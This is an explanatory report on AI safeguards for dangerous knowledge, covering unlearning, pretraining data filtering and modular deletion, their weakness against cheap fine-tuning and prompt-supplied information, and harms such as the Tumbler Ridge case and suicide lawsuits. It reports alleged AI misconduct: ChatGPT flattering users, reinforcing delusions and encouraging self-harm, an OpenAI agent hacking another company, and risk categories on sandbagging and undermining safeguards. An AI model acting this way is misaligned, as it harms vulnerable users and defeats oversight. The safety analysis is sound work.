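This is a large improvement on a method that failed completely, but 36% is still above guessing, and a determined attacker could collect far more than 60 examples. The test bed is also dated. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, also from November 2026, still compares its method with RMU on WMDP, using Zephyr and an even smaller model, and reports slightly better results on both forgetting and general knowledge. Neither result shows how unlearning would perform on a current frontier model, which has more knowledge to remove and is better at reasoning from what remains.

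### Use by frontier developers

The Frontier Model Forum lists targeted unlearning among the ways developers can limit a model's capabilities. No frontier developer appears to have disclosed using it to remove dangerous knowledge from a deployed model.

Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science blog that existing unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful content without impairing other abilities, and then tested removing the material before training instead. It has also tried placing virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in separate modules during training. In Anthropic's tests, deleting a module removed the corresponding ability without degrading general performance.

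Convenience probably matters too, since a company can quickly retrain a classifier or switch it off for a vetted laboratory, whereas unlearning would require it to maintain a second version of the model. But losing knowledge of harmless virology might matter less to a company like Anthropic than the RMU scores suggest, because Fable 5 already passes most virology questions to a weaker model. Unlearning could then add protection when a jailbreak gets past the classifier, provided the unlearning method withstood the jailbreak better than RMU did.

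Developers of open-weight models need unlearning most, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers or account checks. But anyone who downloads the model can also retrain it, which is the attack unlearning resists least well.

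## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Unlike unlearning, filtering the training data leaves little hidden knowledge in the model, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. The list of domains matters more for filtering than for any other safeguard, because a developer must choose them before training starts.

### Building a filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, gives the fullest public account of a filter. The researchers first defined what to remove as the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. They used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on those subjects.

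They then screened the training data in two stages. A text search approved every document with fewer than two of the listed terms, which was more than 90% of them, using almost no computation. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, then classified each remaining document as covering the target subject or only ordinary biology. Screening took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

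To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the text search had caught. This cut 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed only 5.0% because the classifier readmitted nearly half of the documents the search had caught.

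### What the filtered models lacked

The unfiltered model answered just over half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore used two harder versions of the test. One left out questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and the other hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

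The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology, including in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

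Filtering did best when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training protections. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged.

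Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs only about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is not much of an obstacle but argue that good training material may be, since even the harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce. That is plausible for knowledge scattered across specialist papers. But material that a developer filters out of its training data usually stays on the web, and nobody has measured how carefully an attacker would need to select it.

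The researchers also tried training the models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make their ignorance last longer. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

### When the prompt supplies the information

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented them from doing so, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

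Someone who can find the right passage to give a filtered model could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is reassuring for single facts, but less so for tasks that require combining many papers, where a capable model would help a novice most. Current models can also often search for the papers themselves. The test used short factual questions, so it doesn't show how much a filtered model could do with many papers.

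This weakness could be useful to a company that runs its own service. The company could train one filtered model and give only vetted biologists access to a database of the missing material.

### Anthropic's filter for four kinds of weapon

*Deep Ignorance* covered only biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from checking them against a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply a written constitution.

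Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. Chen and colleagues instead screened everything with a much smaller classifier, and in one version used Sonnet to check the documents the classifier flagged. Models trained on data from this two-step filter scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest this happened because real documents differed from the artificial ones and because harm is hard to define in a prompt. A developer adding a new domain could easily have the same problem, because it will often have few real examples to test its filter on.

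The small classifier worked better alone. At the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code, mathematics, or harmless chemistry and biology. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the margin above random guessing fell by a third. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the result is better evidence about whether a filter can be selective than about how much danger it would remove from a frontier model. The researchers did not test whether further training could restore the knowledge.

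### Open-weight protein models

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which have few other defences. Developers of specialised biological models often publish the weights. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models have safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) described filtering for such models as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". In the underlying study, Maiwald and colleagues used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with four different filters. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest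 removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. One test asked models to predict how mutations affect a protein, and compared the predictions with laboratory results. From the smallest model size to the largest, models trained without any viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The effect varied widely between viruses, however. In the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a loss for only one viral family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost no loss.

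Restoring the lost performance took less than $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Based on their figures, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation as restoring one a twentieth of its size. If that pattern held, restoring a 30-billion-parameter model would cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars, which would deter very few people.

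Protein models also lack the other barrier that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe a similar result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. After other researchers added such data, the model gained a modest ability to predict immune evasion. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough.

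These tests measured how well the models predict, and there is no accepted way to estimate the risk of harm from that. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

### Neighbouring subjects

Filtering can weaken a model's knowledge of adjacent subjects, either because the filter removes harmless documents by mistake or because the model needs the removed material to understand those subjects.

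Filters often remove harmless documents. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The filtered models still did well on tests of general ability, probably because the web contains many other documents on most harmless subjects. Virology is the most likely exception. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with WMDP, so their results cannot show whether filtering damages it as badly as unlearning did. In Anthropic's experiment, making the filter too aggressive mainly hurt harmless chemistry and biology.

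A developer might accept such losses if removing neighbouring subjects made the protection much stronger. Shilov and colleagues tested this on small models trained on Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and their strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, and included RMU, the unlearning method, for comparison.

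| Method | Biology text needed to catch up (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |

Removing three more subjects raised the amount by only about 8%. The protein study also found diminishing returns in its second-largest model. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large.

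In protein models, too, filtering some viral families out of the training data hardly changed performance on the others, and the models did about as well as before on non-viral proteins. This benefits legitimate users, but it also means that the safeguard gives almost no protection against viruses missing from the filter list, so a developer or regulator has to name each dangerous family.

Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this gave a better balance between lost and retained knowledge. It still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because its classifier looks for text related to a dangerous subject rather than text that makes a model better at a dangerous task.

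### Rare facts and common skills

That distinction helps explain why filtering suits some harm domains better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. The details of modifying a virus are an example, since a model is unlikely to work them out from unrelated text.

Filtering is much less reliable for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two projects that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and whose models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones after safety training. They suggest that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a related problem in a later stage of training, where a model learns from another model's example answers. For two unwanted behaviours,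 including confusion about the date, dropping some small sets of examples did not remove the behaviour, but having a different model answer the same prompts did.

Cyberattacks require both kinds of learning. Filtering out manuals for particular malware might leave a model knowing less about that malware. But finding a flaw means working out what a program does when it receives unexpected input, and a model learns to do that from ordinary code, bug reports and textbooks. Removing all of this would make the model bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

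Filtering's weakness against information supplied in the prompt is also worse in cybersecurity. An attacker usually has the target's code or can probe the running system, so the prompt already contains the most important facts and the model only has to reason about them.

There is little direct evidence on whether filtering the training data makes a model worse at finding software flaws. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, but their cyber data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the models predicted such text. Ordinary code stayed in the training data, so a model could become worse at predicting security papers and still be good at finding flaws.

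A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how much a model can learn from the data left after filtering. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories with certain topics left out. On one omitted topic, stories about deadlines, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. Most of what it needed was evidently in the other stories. Cyber skills probably resemble this case more than virology does, so filtering should slow a model's learning of them without preventing it.

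### Changing the list after training

A developer can retrain a classifier in under an hour when a new threat appears. Revising a training filter is just as easy, but the change has no effect until the developer trains another model on the newly filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, training took about 120 times as much computation as the classifier stage of the filter. For a frontier model, adding one overlooked subject to the filter could cost most of what a new model costs, and already downloaded copies of an open-weight model would still contain the old knowledge.

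Taking a subject off the list is much easier, because the developer can train the finished model on the missing material, and the protein study suggests that it would catch up quickly. This favours starting with a long list, as long as the filtering doesn't do too much damage to neighbouring subjects. In practice, developers may just reuse old lists. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from its open-weight model by "reusing" an existing filter. Outsiders know little about what such filters contain. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training.

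The problem is worse when different users need access to different subjects. With filtering, a developer who wants to switch four subjects on or off independently would need 16 training runs, one for each combination. Anthropic and its collaborators have therefore tried to confine the knowledge of each subject to parameters that they can delete later.

Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's parameters for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only those parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method matched the strict filter's resistance to relearning and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects for the same amount of forgetting, though general learning took 6% more computation. It was also less affected by labelling mistakes. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, filtering lost much of its effect when even a little Spanish went unlabelled.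 The reserved-parameter method lost its effect more slowly, because unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the parameters that would later be set to zero.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects by adding a small module for each one to every layer of the model. In their main test, an 800-million-parameter model had four such modules, including one for virology and one for a rare programming language. Deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and one training run produced all 16 combinations of kept and deleted modules. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

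Their durability test was mild, using only about half a million tokens of further training, several hundred times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, a difficulty that filtering also faces in cybersecurity.

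Modules make a cautious list easier to keep, since a developer can include a doubtful subject and decide after training whether to delete it. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 in the experiment with children's stories, removal became only modestly less effective. But someone still has to label the text for each subject before training. If a developer overlooks crop disease at that stage, knowledge of it will be spread through the rest of the model, with no module to delete.

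## Harms outside the catastrophic-risk lists

OpenAI reserves its most demanding safeguards for three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The lawsuits against it mostly concern other harms. Families, nine US states and the Canadian province of British Columbia have sued the company over suicides, delusions and violence to which ChatGPT allegedly contributed. OpenAI does have some safeguards against all of these harms. In the best-documented case, its monitoring flagged a school shooter's account more than seven months before the attack.

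### Protections that apply to every subject

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to that model family, the company's usage policies apply to all of its services. The list of catastrophic risks has the narrower purpose of preparing for new capabilities that could cause severe harm.

Several layers enforce the policies. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to show the user local crisis services. Automated systems scan accounts for misuse, including signs of violence, and human reviewers can ban a user or alert the police. Some subjects that aren't on the catastrophic-risk lists have an extra safeguard outside the model. For example, OpenAI uses one to keep graphic sexual content from reaching users.

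What these subjects lack are the capability thresholds and most of the outside attack testing that listed domains receive.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

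The attacker's use of ChatGPT became public within two weeks. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled her account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for finding repeat violators had missed.

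British Columbia also alleges, in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 21 September, that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan the shooting and that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. For the second claim, it relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. OpenAI has confirmed only that staff considered a referral. The attacker's conversations with ChatGPT would help settle whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision, but the province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

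According to OpenAI, its monitoring detected the danger well enough to trigger a ban. The company failed afterwards, when it decided not to call the police and missed the second account. A better classifier for violent content would not have fixed either failure. Adding mass shootings to the catastrophic-risk list would have helped only if it had also changed how the company handled flagged accounts.

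OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A user can now be referred without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, possibly before the attack. But the new criteria don't affect a closed case unless someone reopens it, and OpenAI did not promise in the letter to recheck old bans.

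Lower thresholds also bring more innocent people to the attention of the police. Suppose 50 of a service's 500 million users are planning a killing, and a detector finds 45 of them but wrongly flags one user in 100,000. It would flag about 5,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Human reviewers can remove some of the wrong flags, but only if the conversations contain enough to distinguish a plan from a crime novel or an outburst of anger.

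Other cases of violence are less well documented. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. Timm and colleagues also cite reports of lone actors who used models to plan mass shootings and bombings.

### Suicide and delusion

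In most of the suicide and delusion cases, the person at risk was the user, and much of the alleged harm came from how ChatGPT behaved over time. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The groups claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, even when they had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). One group, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing. In a separate case, a chatbot allegedly helped a teenager plan his suicide and wrote a note for him, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

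Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. ChatGPT then allegedly reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

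The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, so a court could find that OpenAI misled customers about safety without deciding that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The suits also involve harms both on and off the catastrophic-risk lists. They cite a July incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked another AI company, and some seek limits on self-improving models.

Other companies face similar complaints. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Forty-two attorneys general have also written to companies including Google, Meta and Anthropic. Their letter followed a lawsuit in Connecticut that blames a murder-suicide on delusions allegedly caused by AI.

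A filter that detects forbidden information is poorly suited to preventing these harms. A delusion can grow over dozens of agreeable replies, none of which would break a rule on its own. Cutting off the conversation can also be dangerous, because someone in crisis may need an answer. OpenAI has therefore worked with clinicians to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional help. The company also sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds users to take breaks during long sessions.

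In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide and sexual conversations. All the incidents in the eight states' lawsuits may predate it, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

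### Fraud

Fraud is harder to trace to a particular model. Victims can't see which tool wrote the message they received, and developers, who can see the user's account, seldom learn who lost money. Public evidence about safeguards against fraud therefore comes mainly from developers' tests.

The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within policy 99.7% of the time in OpenAI's difficult test conversations on nonviolent crime, a category that presumably includes fraud. This was its best result in any category, compared with 95.9% on violent crime and 90.6% on extremism. OpenAI also reports in *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to commit fraud using outside tools.

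These results are encouraging for requests that reveal a criminal aim, but a fraudster often doesn't need to reveal one. A friendly message to a stranger or a polite reminder about an unpaid bill looks innocent by itself, so account monitoring probably matters more than refusals against fraud.

### Testing whole conversations

Violence and self-harm present a similar difficulty. Someone might describe a grudge against a colleague on Monday, then ask on Thursday when the office car park is empty. The question sounds ordinary unless the model has access to Monday's conversation.

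OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two responses to this problem. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation, and it introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

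On deliberately difficult tests using long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a 50% improvement means that the earlier system responded as intended in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm tests (100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67). If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%.

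The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat an innocent user as dangerous or miss a real warning. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI also tests models with simulated users, whose messages change in response to the model's answers. The table compares scores on two of its self-harm tests, a fixed one that grades only the last answer in a conversation and a simulated-user one that grades every answer.

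| Share of answers within policy | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed self-harm conversations | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Simulated self-harm conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The fixed test showed almost no change between June and August, but the simulated test showed a statistically significant decline. If each answer were independent, that decline would reduce the chance that all ten answers in a conversation stayed within policy from 71% to 35%. Unsafe answers probably cluster in particular conversations, so the true difference is likely to be smaller. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails in normal use.

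OpenAI released the August update despite this result. It had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm during online experiments, and said it would investigate why the two results differed. Experiments with real users are better evidence of how often a problem occurs, but they may miss the kind of rare, severe conversations the simulation was built to find.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention. The model has to notice the pattern and try to calm the situation. The jailbreak tests, by contrast, always contain a harmful request. OpenAI ran the violence and self-harm tests with and without information from earlier conversations, and reports significant gains on every set.

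Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. If OpenAI used the August version of Sol for comparison, the baseline for self-harm was fairly low, because that version had scored below its predecessor. By October, OpenAI's system cards also included the MentalHealthBench test.

The work on conversation history, developed for unlisted harms, may also have helped in a listed domain. In May, OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology or cybersecurity. By August, it was describing improvements in how Astra's cyber safeguards handled context from several conversations. It has not said whether those safeguards use the same method.

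### Do the lists draw effort away from commoner harms?

Critics of the catastrophic-risk lists can argue that suicide, delusion and ordinary violence already affect many people, while the feared pandemic has not happened. They can also point to the UK AI Security Institute's finding that one model's safeguards took hours to break for biology but only minutes for other harms.

OpenAI's release decisions offer some support for this view. Before launching GPT-6.2, OpenAI repaired the weak biology refusals that SecureBio had found. When a self-harm score fell in August, OpenAI released the model and continued to monitor it. OpenAI had reassuring evidence from real users in the second case, so the comparison is imperfect, but a decline in a listed domain seems more likely to be repaired before release.

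It is much harder to show that work on the lists caused the weaker protection elsewhere. That would require evidence that the same people and computing power would otherwise have gone to more common harms, and OpenAI has published no breakdown of its spending. Some of the work also requires different people, since the more than 170 mental health experts OpenAI has consulted could not have replaced its virologists. Engineers and computing power are easier to move between projects, so there is probably some competition for them. Even so, OpenAI expanded its protections for both kinds of harm in 2026.

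The argument for treating catastrophic risks separately is that they are so severe. Suppose, for illustration, that a model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, the same as for a common harm that kills 1,000 people every year. But nobody can measure such a small probability well. And even if the expected tolls are equal, a month spent on a few simple changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in distress might save more lives than a month spent improving an already strong biology classifier.

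A better argument for separate treatment is that ordinary moderation depends heavily on learning from failures. OpenAI revised its referral criteria further after the meetings that followed Tumbler Ridge, and it can keep improving how ChatGPT responds to distress as new cases appear. A company may not get the chance to make corrections after a pandemic. That justifies building stronger safeguards in advance for mass-casualty harms. But it doesn't show that ordinary moderation is adequate for other harms, because each correction comes too late for the people already harmed.

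### What incident counts can show

A single well-documented case can prove that a gap exists. The Tumbler Ridge case showed that OpenAI could detect and ban a dangerous user without telling the police, and that the user could hold a second account unnoticed. The number of cases is much less informative, because it depends on which harms become visible and who decides to sue.

The eight state lawsuits are one coordinated effort, and the same two groups filed all seven of the November 2025 suits, so the fifteen lawsuits should not be counted as fifteen independent signs of danger. OpenAI would also attract more suits than its rivals even if every chatbot were equally safe, since the states say ChatGPT has nearly half the American market. And because lawsuits take months or years to prepare, they mostly describe older models. The November suits concerned GPT-4o, so they give a court considerable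 evidence about past conduct but little about how GPT-6 Astra behaves.

Some harms are also more visible than others. A suicide may leave a chat history and relatives with reason to read it, while a small fraud usually leaves neither. When a ban or a police visit prevents an attack, the case rarely becomes public, so successful safeguards are almost invisible.

An absence of incidents is also weak evidence that the safeguards in a listed domain work. If mass-casualty biological attacks involving a chatbot occurred at random at an average rate of three every four years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's launch (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The true rate is probably far lower, but an absence of attacks would not by itself establish that, or show whether the safeguards were the reason.

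Rates would be more useful than counts. For violence, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI flags, bans and refers to the police, and how many of the referrals turn out to involve a real threat. In its letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI committed to transparency about its reports to the police, which could supply some of these figures.

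## How companies choose their lists: OpenAI's five criteria and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first domain list, published in December 2023, included persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion and published the criteria it now uses to decide what belongs on the list. Outsiders can therefore check the removal against OpenAI's own criteria, which they can rarely do when a company leaves a subject off from the start.

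### From the 2023 list to the 2025 list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and improve itself. OpenAI described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and said the list was almost certainly incomplete.

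The 2023 document also explains why OpenAI divided the risks by subject. Tuning a model for one subject gives a better picture of the worst it could do there, and each subject needs its own specialists. Protections tailored to one subject also reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions", which is the basic argument for domain-scoped safeguards.

The 2025 version divides its list into tracked categories and research categories. For each tracked category, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, tests new models against them, and prepares safeguards for any model that crosses one. For each research category, it studies the threat and tries to develop good tests.

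| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked separately |
| Acting alone over long periods; surviving and replicating | Tracked, within model autonomy | Two research categories |
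| Underperforming on tests; undermining safeguards | No separate category | Two research categories |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |

OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons because building one takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and because nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It said it would still build safeguards against high-risk questions about them. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks in that domain, although OpenAI's external filters blocked far fewer plain requests there than in biology.

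The list can't fully explain that difference, because it includes chemical weapons and the same filters blocked almost no plain chemical requests. A footnote in the 2025 framework may help explain it. Although biology and chemistry share an entry on the list, OpenAI gives priority to tests of biological capability, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as an indicator for chemistry too.

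OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations, instead of making it a research category. Two research categories still cover parts of persuasion. The one on long-range autonomy includes tricking people where an attack requires it, and the one on undermining safeguards includes deception by the model.

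### The five criteria and who applies them

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a tracked category if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
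4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A change in scale, in cost or in who could do it counts as new.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

The 2021 baseline for novelty makes the list more stable. If OpenAI compared each model with its current rivals, a dangerous ability could drop off the list because several companies had released models with it. Anthropic does compare its models with current rivals when it decides which searches for software flaws to block.

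OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements in a domain if a rival releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protections. It must first confirm the facts about the rival's model, announce the change and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. According to Fortune (2025), AI safety and security experts were divided over the April changes as a whole.

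An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but the experts have no vote.

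The executives who want to launch a model therefore also decide which subjects can delay a launch. This makes the published criteria more important, because outsiders have little else for judging the decision to remove persuasion. It doesn't show that the executives made that decision for commercial reasons.

### Persuasion under the five criteria

OpenAI explained the removal briefly, without going through the criteria one by one. It said that the framework covers only severe harms, as OpenAI defines them, and that persuasion "risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where online content came from.

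When OpenAI removed persuasion, it also dropped the launch and security requirements tied to that risk. The 2023 framework rated a model "Medium" if it was as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" meant as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and "Critical" meant able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. A model rated High could not launch until safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium. OpenAI would also have had to protect the model from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation operations.

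Two studies from 2026 happen to resemble tests that OpenAI sketched in 2023. One of those tests compared AI with humans at raising money for charity. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, and that it also out-persuaded debate champions. These results are well above the old Medium level, though beating an expert in one conversation is still far from persuading a whole country.

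In another sketch, a digital "friend" changed someone's political beliefs over a long series of conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something similar in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a particular economic policy whenever that policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

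Reasonable judges could still disagree on every criterion.

| Criterion | Why persuasion might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A chatbot could help someone swing an election or incite violence | The path from changed opinions to mass harm is long and depends on many other people |
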